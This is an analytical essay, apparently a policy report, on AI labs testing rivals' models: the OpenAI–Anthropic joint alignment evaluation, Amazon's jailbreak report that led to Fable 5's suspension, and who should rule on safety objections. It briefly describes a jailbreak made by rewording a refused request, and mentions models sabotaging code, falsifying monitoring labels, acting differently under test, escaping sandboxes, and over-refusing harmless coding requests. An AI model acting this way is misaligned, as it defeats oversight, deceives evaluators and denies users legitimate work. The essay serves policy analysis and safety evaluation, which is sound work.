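Both companies published results that favored a competitor, which is better evidence of honesty than criticism would be. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of what it measured. (*Aligned* roughly means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend.) OpenAI reported that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's.

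OpenAI also warned that its jailbreak scores made the Claude models look worse than they were. An automated grader scored the answers, and OpenAI's staff then read many of the failures. In one test prompt, a landlord wanted to keep out families, old people and disabled people without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 recommended lawful criteria, such as income and references, that apply equally to every applicant, and the grader failed it. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with the Claude models. OpenAI concluded that these mistakes accounted for most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

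If OpenAI had published the scores without checking them by hand, it would have unintentionally made an unfair claim about a competitor. Anthropic ran a similar risk because it relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the results. Many of its tests also gave the models tools in a text format that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, and Anthropic acknowledged that this may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. A lab with one week to review a model before launch will struggle to fix many such problems in time.

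Other parts of the tests probably favored the competitor. OpenAI had built almost all of its scheming scenarios to trip up its own smaller reasoning models, and people attacking particular models had written many of the prompts in its test of conflicting instructions. A lab's tests are best at finding faults it has already seen in its own products. Rivals may have the skill to test each other's models, as Musk says, but they would need to adapt their tests. OpenAI says it made only minimal adjustments.

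Outright lies would have been risky because each company could presumably check the other's claims against its own logs, and Anthropic released test materials that others could use. The two reports came out simultaneously, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But OpenAI's report included a response to Anthropic's findings, so OpenAI must have seen at least the main ones before it published. Sharing findings early helps to catch mistakes, but it also lets a company ask for gentler wording, and outsiders can't tell whether either company did.

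The tone was polite. OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers and said that the faults they found "generally align with our own active research priorities". It also said several times that GPT-5, which it had released earlier that month, had improved in the same areas. The closest it came to a demand about Claude was a recommendation to give "specific attention" to how often the models refused to answer. Anthropic said it wasn't acutely worried that any of the models would cause a disaster through sabotage or loss of control, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

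The companies could have been polite without going easy on each other. A company doing its competitor a favor would be unlikely to have published that the competitor's models helped with biological weapons. But fear of collusion led the American auditors' association to ban two firms from reviewing each other directly, and honest reviews and an exchange of favors would both produce a balanced pair of reports.

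Neither company had much to gain from exaggerating. The exercise couldn't delay the models it tested, which were already on sale, and by the time the reports came out, OpenAI had a new flagship model to sell. The companies also volunteered, and probably wouldn't have if either had expected a hostile review. So the exercise shows that two rivals can review each other fairly when little money is at stake, but it's weak evidence about what they would do in the week before an important launch.

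A lab can profit from publishing a harsh review of a rival's product even if the review causes no delay. Suppose the report costs a developer of Anthropic's size 1% of one week's revenue, or about $13 million. If the reviewing lab wins a third of that and keeps 40% after costs, as assumed earlier, it gains about $1.7 million, more than the $0.5 million it might spend on the review. That could tempt a lab to exaggerate, but customers can return to the developer once someone reruns the test and finds nothing wrong.

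### Who controls access

Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic withdrew API access from another team at OpenAI. It said OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to improve competing products. Zeff (2025) reports in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that the co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, said the withdrawal was unrelated to the safety tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

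Zaremba's account is plausible, and even after the other team had lost access, OpenAI published its warning that the scores were unfair to Claude. But the dispute shows how much a reviewing lab depends on the company it reviews. A developer can cut off a critic's access and cite copying as the reason, perhaps correctly. A lab that hopes to test the developer's next model therefore has a reason to be careful about what it publishes on the current one.

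Anthropic said such exercises would be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. That seems sensible, since a company can test its own models earlier and with much better access. It also suggests that neither company should rely on a rival to find what its own testers missed.

### The agreement they didn't finish

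In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed making the arrangement more formal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September and placed them before that year's series of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarizes the terms. A legally binding contract would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, to look for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. Both promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

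The promise about data was presumably meant to prevent copying, which the companies were worried about generally. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that they had begun sharing information to detect copying by Chinese companies.

But deleting the data could make a complaint harder to prove. If a lab reports a jailbreak and then deletes the transcripts, the main record left is in the logs of the developer it is accusing. The developer might then update its model, and the lab couldn't show that the attack ever worked. Letting a third party keep a copy would solve most of this problem without helping either company train a model.

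The talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests that lawyers may have worried that a tester would learn where a competitor's model breaks and could copy the model's answers. They may also have worried that a company warned in writing by a rival couldn't easily claim later that it didn't know about the danger. Musk has said that if a developer released a model after such a warning and something went wrong, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

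This is a guess about motives, and the first part explains less than it seems to. The deal covered only models that each company could already buy access to, and the companies had done the same exchange a year earlier without a contract. Liability is a better explanation, because a formal testing program would regularly produce written warnings, and a company that stayed out would receive fewer of them.

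If Musk is right about liability, private advice has more influence than it appears to. A developer can ignore a rival's email, but its lawyers will have to consider how a jury would react to it. That makes a true warning more likely to work. It also gives a dishonest lab an easy way to cause trouble, since the developer's lawyers may want every warning investigated, even frivolous ones.

The idea still has supporters. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", Ehsan reports. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic, so it would lose money if either had a serious accident. OpenAI said in September that it was doing safety work with Anthropic and Google, which could give the companies a chance to return to the deal.

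AI developers don't need an agreement to test rivals' models that are already on sale. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an October 2025 study that used more than 300,000 questions to test how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI choose between conflicting values. In July 2026, the blog added four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. But a lab with an ordinary customer account couldn't find out what a competitor's model would do if its safeguards failed.

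## Amazon's warning about Anthropic's Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon warned US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak in Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. By the following night, Anthropic had withdrawn the model from all its customers. Musk later cited the warning as his example of competitors keeping each other honest. But Amazon isn't a typical rival, because it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the government, not Amazon, made the decision that took the model off the market.

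### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations, which used it to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to keep people from using the model's hacking skills. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials hadn't objected.

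Amazon's researchers tested Fable that week and found a way past its filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

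People familiar with Amazon gave an account that makes the warning sound almost accidental. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report. Politico's source, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was responding to a request, which is less suspicious than volunteering a complaint.

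Accounts of Friday also differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about the jailbreak and nobody had yet called it a national security matter.

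The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to stop any foreign national from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who had been sending Fable a greeting about once a minute, got his last reply at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time, about three and a half days after Fable went on sale.

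### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. The Commerce Department made its first concession on June 26, when it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of June 30, and Fable returned the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers lost Fable for 18 full days, from June 13 to June 30, plus a few hours at either end. Approved American organizations lost Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and many other partners were still waiting for it at the end of June.

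Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised to let government officials test models that substantially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. It said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work the two sides were already doing, and Anthropic didn't describe any of it as a condition for getting Fable back. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according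 to Fortune (2026). His statement doesn't make it much clearer which changes the government required.

The suspension's cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. The company's revenue averaged about $890 million a week that quarter. If losing a new model costs 3% of weekly revenue, as assumed earlier for a delayed launch, the 18-day suspension would have cost roughly $70 million. The real figure could be much higher, because the company was preparing to sell shares and investors had just seen the government suspend Anthropic's best product.

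### Was the jailbreak real?

Anthropic confirmed that the technique got past its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and says she appears to be the only outside expert who has. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable refused when they asked it directly to look for security problems, but helped when they reworded the request.

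Moussouris argues that this shouldn't count as a bypass, because defenders need AI to help them fix flaws and test the repairs. That seems too generous to Anthropic. If a model refuses a task and then does much the same task when someone rewords the request, its safeguards have failed, even if the task is harmless.

Anthropic takes a position in between. It had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak would have to get past the blocks on harmless tasks before it reached dangerous ones. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique unlocked only harmless tasks.

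Amazon's discovery gives some support to Musk's claim about rivals' skill. Anthropic said its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers still found a narrow jailbreak within two days of the release. But Anthropic had said at launch that such jailbreaks were likely, so finding one was less of an achievement than finding a method that unlocked everything the safeguards blocked would have been.

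### How serious was it?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In its later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

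Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs but was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire. Dozens of security executives signed a letter against the controls. The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper.

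Anthropic's first statement also left out the exploit code. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable's filters should block, which included developing exploits. Amazon had therefore found at least one output that looks like something Fable was supposed to refuse. However, Moussouris describes the same material as scripts for testing fixes, which the researchers produced through several manual steps.

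Another problem is that the comparison to weaker models shows only that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Researchers who want to show that a filter fails can use easy code, but an attacker could try the same technique on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, while officials insisted that it unlocked dangerous abilities. The quickest way to settle that disagreement would have been to try the technique on harder code, since a test on known and planted flaws can't settle it.

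Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and takes account of:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, it scores 0 overall, regardless of its other three scores. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would therefore score 0. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this rule when it proposed it, but the rule is sensible because it would also expose an exaggerated report about textbook malware.

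None of this shows that Amazon exaggerated. Its written report seems to have been accurate, and nobody has published a record of how Jassy described it to Bessent.

### Did Amazon pick its moment?

Amazon can't have held back a finding about the released Fable for long, since Jassy made his calls only two days after the launch. Amazon also told Anthropic before it told the government, according to Herrera and Nolan.

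A better criticism is that Amazon moved too quickly. Anthropic had at most two days to fix the problem before officials heard about it, whereas Google's Project Zero gives a software maker seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw. Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security company Veracode, said the normal remedy is to tell the developer and let it patch the flaw. Going to the government that quickly would make sense for a jailbreak that could help someone attack a bank tomorrow, but what Amazon had demonstrated was far milder. Still, if officials had asked Amazon what it thought of Fable, it could hardly have kept quiet about the jailbreak.

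### Would Amazon have gained?

Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) points out that Amazon's own Nova models compete with Claude for business customers. Amazon also sells other developers' models through its cloud service. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), cloud analyst David Linthicum said that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, said Amazon was losing the race to build frontier models, so it wouldn't suffer much if the leader had a setback. Jassy would almost certainly have known that the administration and Anthropic were on bad terms, though Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls.

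These are reasons to suspect a motive, but not evidence that Jassy acted on one. Amazon also had financial reasons to want Anthropic to succeed. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to put in up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. In return, Anthropic had committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, the Miami Herald reported. Amazon also offered Fable to its own cloud customers, so it lost sales in the shutdown. In the quarter that included the shutdown, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, most of it from its Anthropic investments, according to Fortune (2026).

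By a rough estimate, using the earlier assumptions about diverted sales and profit margins, a suspension that cost Anthropic $70 million would have earned Amazon about $9 million. If Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $50 billion, which is probably too low, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon $500 million, more than 50 times that gain.

Amazon could still have had a commercial motive, even if it lost money on its shares. It sells cloud services to governments and might have wanted to look like a responsible adviser, or to avoid blame if criminals misused a model it hosted. An executive who runs a competing product may also care more about that product than about the value of the company's investments. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. No published account establishes that it acted for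 commercial gain, and from the public information, concern about security seems the more likely explanation.

Other companies complained too. Axios reported that at least five others called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, though GeekWire read this as at least five including Amazon. Neither named the others. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Arab News, also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. If any of the other companies was a direct competitor with no shares in Anthropic, it had much more to gain than Amazon did. It would be useful to know what, if anything, those companies had tested.

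### What the government did with the warning

The administration blames Anthropic for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

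The claim that Anthropic ignored a known problem combines two accusations. The first, that it knew some jailbreak was likely, is certainly true, as Anthropic said publicly, but it is also true of every developer. The second, that it refused to fix this one, is disputed. Amodei argued to officials that the bypass was narrow, and they could reasonably have heard that as a refusal. If Anthropic had offered on Friday morning to pause Fable for a few days while it trained a new filter, it might have avoided most of the suspension.

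But some officials had wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before Amazon said anything. The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organization with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

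The order fits those older worries better than it fits Amazon's report. An American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can, so a ban based on nationality doesn't address the problem. And a way around Fable's filters is no reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to organizations that Anthropic trusted. Export controls may have been the fastest legal tool available. Still, Amazon's warning probably gave officials an occasion to do what several of them already wanted to do.

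The order was out of proportion to the jailbreak alone. It removed a product used by hospitals, companies and security teams because of a technique that had been shown to produce only results that much weaker models could also produce. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted its order. The suspicion about China might justify a stronger response than the jailbreak does, but the government hasn't published evidence for it.

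Amazon used two of the powers a reviewing lab could have, advising the developer privately and referring the matter to an authority. It had no power to stop sales, and no published account describes it asking for that. The government responded to the referral by imposing something much like a hold, without a published standard or a neutral technical ruling. Rules requiring either might have led to a shorter suspension or none. An honest warning and a strategic one would have had the same result here, because officials acted before anyone had worked out how serious the jailbreak was.

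### How far the case applies to review before release

Amazon tested a model that was already on sale, and Anthropic had no comparable chance to delay one of Amazon's. The case therefore can't show whether two labs reviewing each other's unreleased models would be lenient with each other. It also can't show how often rivals would raise false alarms, since this alarm was true. The public heard about the warning because it led to a shutdown. If a competitor had sent Anthropic a similar report and Anthropic had fixed the problem the same week, probably nobody outside the two companies would know.

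A hold before launch would also have different effects. It wouldn't take away a model that customers already use, and a developer that is still testing can often fix a jailbreak without moving its launch date. But outside experts defended Anthropic within days because so many people had noticed that Fable was gone. A developer whose unreleased model was stuck in review might have to argue its case alone.

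The 18 days are close to the three weeks assumed earlier for a referral to an authority, but one case can't confirm that figure. This authority had been feuding with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models and had no settled procedure for judging a jailbreak. A different administration might have given Amazon's report to its own testers and closed the matter in a day or two, or it might have restricted the model without any warning from a rival. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so their interest in controlling releases went beyond the model Amazon had complained about.

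## Who should decide whether an objection holds

In the Fable case, Amazon found the jailbreak and officials decided what to do about it. These are separate jobs. A reviewer searches a model for failures its developer missed, and then someone has to decide whether the evidence is sound and whether the danger justifies a delay. Musk's best arguments for rival review are about finding hazards, but he also uses them to argue that officials shouldn't rule on releases.

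### Why a good tester may be a bad judge

Ruling on an objection takes some technical knowledge, because someone has to rerun the test and work out how much the result would help an attacker who already has other tools. Someone also has to weigh the danger against the downsides of delaying the release. An engineer who understands why a filter failed has no special insight into how much risk a hospital should bear so that other people can have a model two weeks sooner.

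Bias also does more harm in a judge than in a tester, because other people can rerun a tester's work before anyone acts on it. Suppose a hazard, if real, would do $1 billion of harm, including $200 million to the developer. A week's delay would remove the hazard but cost customers $20 million in lost use. Diverted sales don't count as a cost to the public, since they only move from one company to another. A neutral decider should delay the model if the chance that the hazard is real is above 2%. The developer, which would lose $15.6 million in profit on the earlier assumptions, would wait only if the chance were above 7.8%. A rival that gains $5.2 million from the delay would impose it even if the chance were zero, unless it feared retaliation. In that case, it might approve a model that should wait.

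### Musk's case against officials

Musk told The Economist that officials who aren't "driving the frontier of AI" will struggle to judge a release, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. His argument seems to be that judging a release takes deep technical understanding, that only people who build frontier models have it, and that they, rather than officials, should therefore do the judging.

The claim about technical understanding is largely right, for the reasons above. The claim that only builders have it is weaker, and OpenAI's testing of its open-weight model gpt-oss is a good counterexample. Before releasing the model, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone could make it by training it further. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such experiments need infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major labs. So it ran them itself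 and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results. The assessors found gaps, and OpenAI changed its final procedure. The assessors couldn't easily have run the experiments, but they could still judge them, much as expert panels at patent offices judge inventions they couldn't have made.

Officials also have more expertise and access than Musk suggests. In May 2026 the US government announced that a task force called TRAINS would test models for national security risks before release. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, it draws on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. Those departments know things about weapons that an AI company doesn't. Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The government can therefore see more of what a model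 can do than a rival with an ordinary API account can.

Musk's claim about the current state of the American testing agency is better supported. The task force belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is less than the $15.6 million a rival might expect to gain from a single three-week hold. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Low pay and frequent turnover would make it hard for any agency to keep good engineers, but Congress could fix that with more money, which OpenAI has asked policymakers to provide.

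Even if every premise were true, it wouldn't follow that rivals should decide whether an objection holds. Courts hear from experts without letting them decide the case. Musk's own comparison supports this too. At the All-In Summit, 李 reports, he likened his plan to the ratings that the American film industry set up to avoid government censorship. But the people who rate American films are parents with no other ties to the industry, not rival studios.

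### Who else could do it

Musk's rivals would be competing for this job with bodies that already exist and several that people have only proposed.

| Possible decider | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Small staff, help from security agencies | Models with few guardrails, by voluntary agreement | No lab money, but close to the White House | Task force designed for rapid response |
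| AI Security Institute (UK) | About eight times CAISSI's budget | Voluntary, sometimes for less than a week | Government money | Has tested models within days |
| Private evaluators such as METR | Specialists, some of them from the labs | Varies by lab | Labs control access, and some evaluators take their money | Already stretched |
| Proposed frontier auditors | Would combine several specialties | Deep, including records and staff | Would need new rules on pay and job moves | Slow at first, then quick updates |
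| Hassabis's standards body | Could afford top staff and computing power | Voluntary, later mandatory | Industry money, government oversight | Somebody has to build it first |
| Amodei's proposed law | Outside testers and evaluators inside labs | Required by law | Government has the last word | Congress has to pass it first |

### Government testers

A government body has the clearest claim to decide whether a hold stands, because it answers to the public and doesn't sell a competing model. But it may have political reasons to favor one company. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally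 to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen, but more money and attention for the center wouldn't help much if a developer is on bad terms with the president, as Anthropic was when it lost Fable. The center's own testers understood Fable and reportedly thought well of its safeguards, but they didn't control the decision.

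The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell a technical ruling from a political one. It would help a little if Congress gave the center's director a fixed term and required the center to publish its technical findings before officials acted on them.

The administration doesn't seem to want to decide whether an objection holds. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quotes an official who said the top companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want" and were free to slow down their own models. But three months earlier, officials had taken a model off the market within days of hearing about a jailbreak. If the government doesn't set up a procedure, it may still intervene, but with less preparation.

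Britain's institute has more money and no part in American politics, but it can't order an American company to hold back a release, and it may get little time to test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the institute both had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Musk wants to give rivals a week or two, which is longer than these testers had, but their time was too short to be a good standard for judging his timetable.

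### Private evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the best access of any outside group so far. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

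OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot program that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four assessors are good choices and that OpenAI may well have met its commitments under a White House accord, but that it has not done what Altman promised.

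An evaluator's contract terms matter as much as its depth of access. In 2025 OpenAI required assessors to sign nondisclosure agreements and reserved the right to review their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. Under the contract excerpts it published, anything an unreleased model produces is confidential. An evaluator who found a serious hazard before launch would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish it. That may be acceptable for an adviser, but someone who rules on objections isn't really neutral if they need the losing side's consent to explain a ruling.

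Financial dependence on labs is less of a problem for METR, which says it takes no funding from frontier labs. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. But an assessor could worry that it would lose the next contract if it wrote a harsh report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organization to handle accreditation and funding, which would make assessors less financially dependent on labs. Even an evaluator that takes no money needs the lab's permission to test an unreleased model, and the lab can withdraw that permission.

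Some White House officials and AI executives think the evaluators are too close to the companies. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR says Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. These ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, where the people who know how to test a model have often worked at a lab.

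Cross-lab review makes the conflict of interest worse, because whoever decides has to be independent of two companies. If Anthropic objected to an OpenAI model, an evaluator that had never worked with OpenAI could still have a reason to please Anthropic. METR has agreements with both companies, which might make it more even-handed in that dispute, since ruling against either one would risk its access to that company's models.

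Evaluators also have too few people for the work they already do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Hiring more evaluators won't solve that problem, and rival testers would face it too.

### Auditors with deeper access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something broader than testing a model. Their auditors would examine a whole company, including its computer security, the models it uses internally and how its managers make safety decisions. They would see confidential records and interview staff. The proposal defines four levels of assurance:

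- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and every frontier developer should start there.
- Level 2 relies less on the company's word and should be the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait for a period before joining a company they had audited or auditing a company they had worked for. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company, and a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that replaced peer review for the auditors of public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work at organizations that might gain business from these changes, including METR and Apollo, but the proposals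 are aimed at the right problems.

An auditor new to the company couldn't do all this in the week before a launch. One that had worked there for months could probably check a rival's objection in a few days, because it would already know how the safeguards worked and whom to ask. But it might have approved those safeguards itself. If a rival then found a flaw in them, the auditor would have to admit missing it in order to uphold the objection. Auditors are therefore better suited to establishing the facts than to deciding whether an objection holds.

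### An industry body or a law

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under government oversight and is funded by them. The new body would develop tests for frontier models and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on security risks. It would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The Decoder reports that testing would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body could screen the most advanced models before release and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

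Industry money would address Musk's complaint about expertise. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue alone, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $68 million a year, nearly seven times CAISSI's budget. A levy on every developer is also safer than a fee paid by the developer under review, because no company can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

The companies could still shape the body's rules together. In *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), one analyst said that self-regulation can't work because companies have to put shareholders first. Another predicted that member companies would dominate the working groups, though he preferred imperfect standards soon to perfect ones late. The second worry is realistic, since in the boiler-code case an executive on the right subcommittee was enough to hurt a competitor. A FINRA for AI would need to keep company employees off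 any panel that ruled on a rival's model.

Amodei would give the final say to the government. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves.

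Sacks could be right that these rules would burden a small competitor more than a company of Anthropic's size. But unlike an agreement among labs, a law can bind a developer that doesn't want to be tested. The embedded evaluators could also find many hazards months before a rival got API access. That would leave less for rivals to find and make it harder for them to present a known problem as an emergency in launch week.

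### What rivals can add

Rivals' private tests are probably their most useful contribution, since a developer can't train its model to pass them. The US center's comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with others used nine public benchmarks and only one internal test. Musk compared rival review to having somebody else proofread a book, because authors stop seeing their own mistakes. An independent evaluator can also catch a developer's mistakes, but five labs with five private sets of tests would check for more problems than a single evaluator would.

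Rivals have also dealt with the same failures in their own models. A lab that has seen its agents escape a sandbox has a better idea of where to look for the next escape. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, a bill meant to build up independent verification, conceded in Fortune (2026) that most frontier safety expertise is still inside the companies, though they expect that to change over time.

Computing power would give a rival only a limited advantage as a reviewer. OpenAI described experiments in which a lab retrains a model to find its worst behavior, but these require access to the model itself. Under Musk's plan a rival would have only an API, so it couldn't run them however many chips it owned. It could still send hundreds of thousands of prompts or have its own AI agents search for jailbreaks, which an evaluator with a small budget might not be able to afford.

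### Keeping a competitor's secrets

Deeper access lets a rival produce better evidence but also reveals more about the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish *black-box* access, where a tester sees only a model's outputs, from *grey-box* access to some of its inner workings and *white-box* access to all of them. Even some grey-box data, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, can help a tester work out the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. If the evaluators were a rival's employees, that knowledge would go directly to a competitor.

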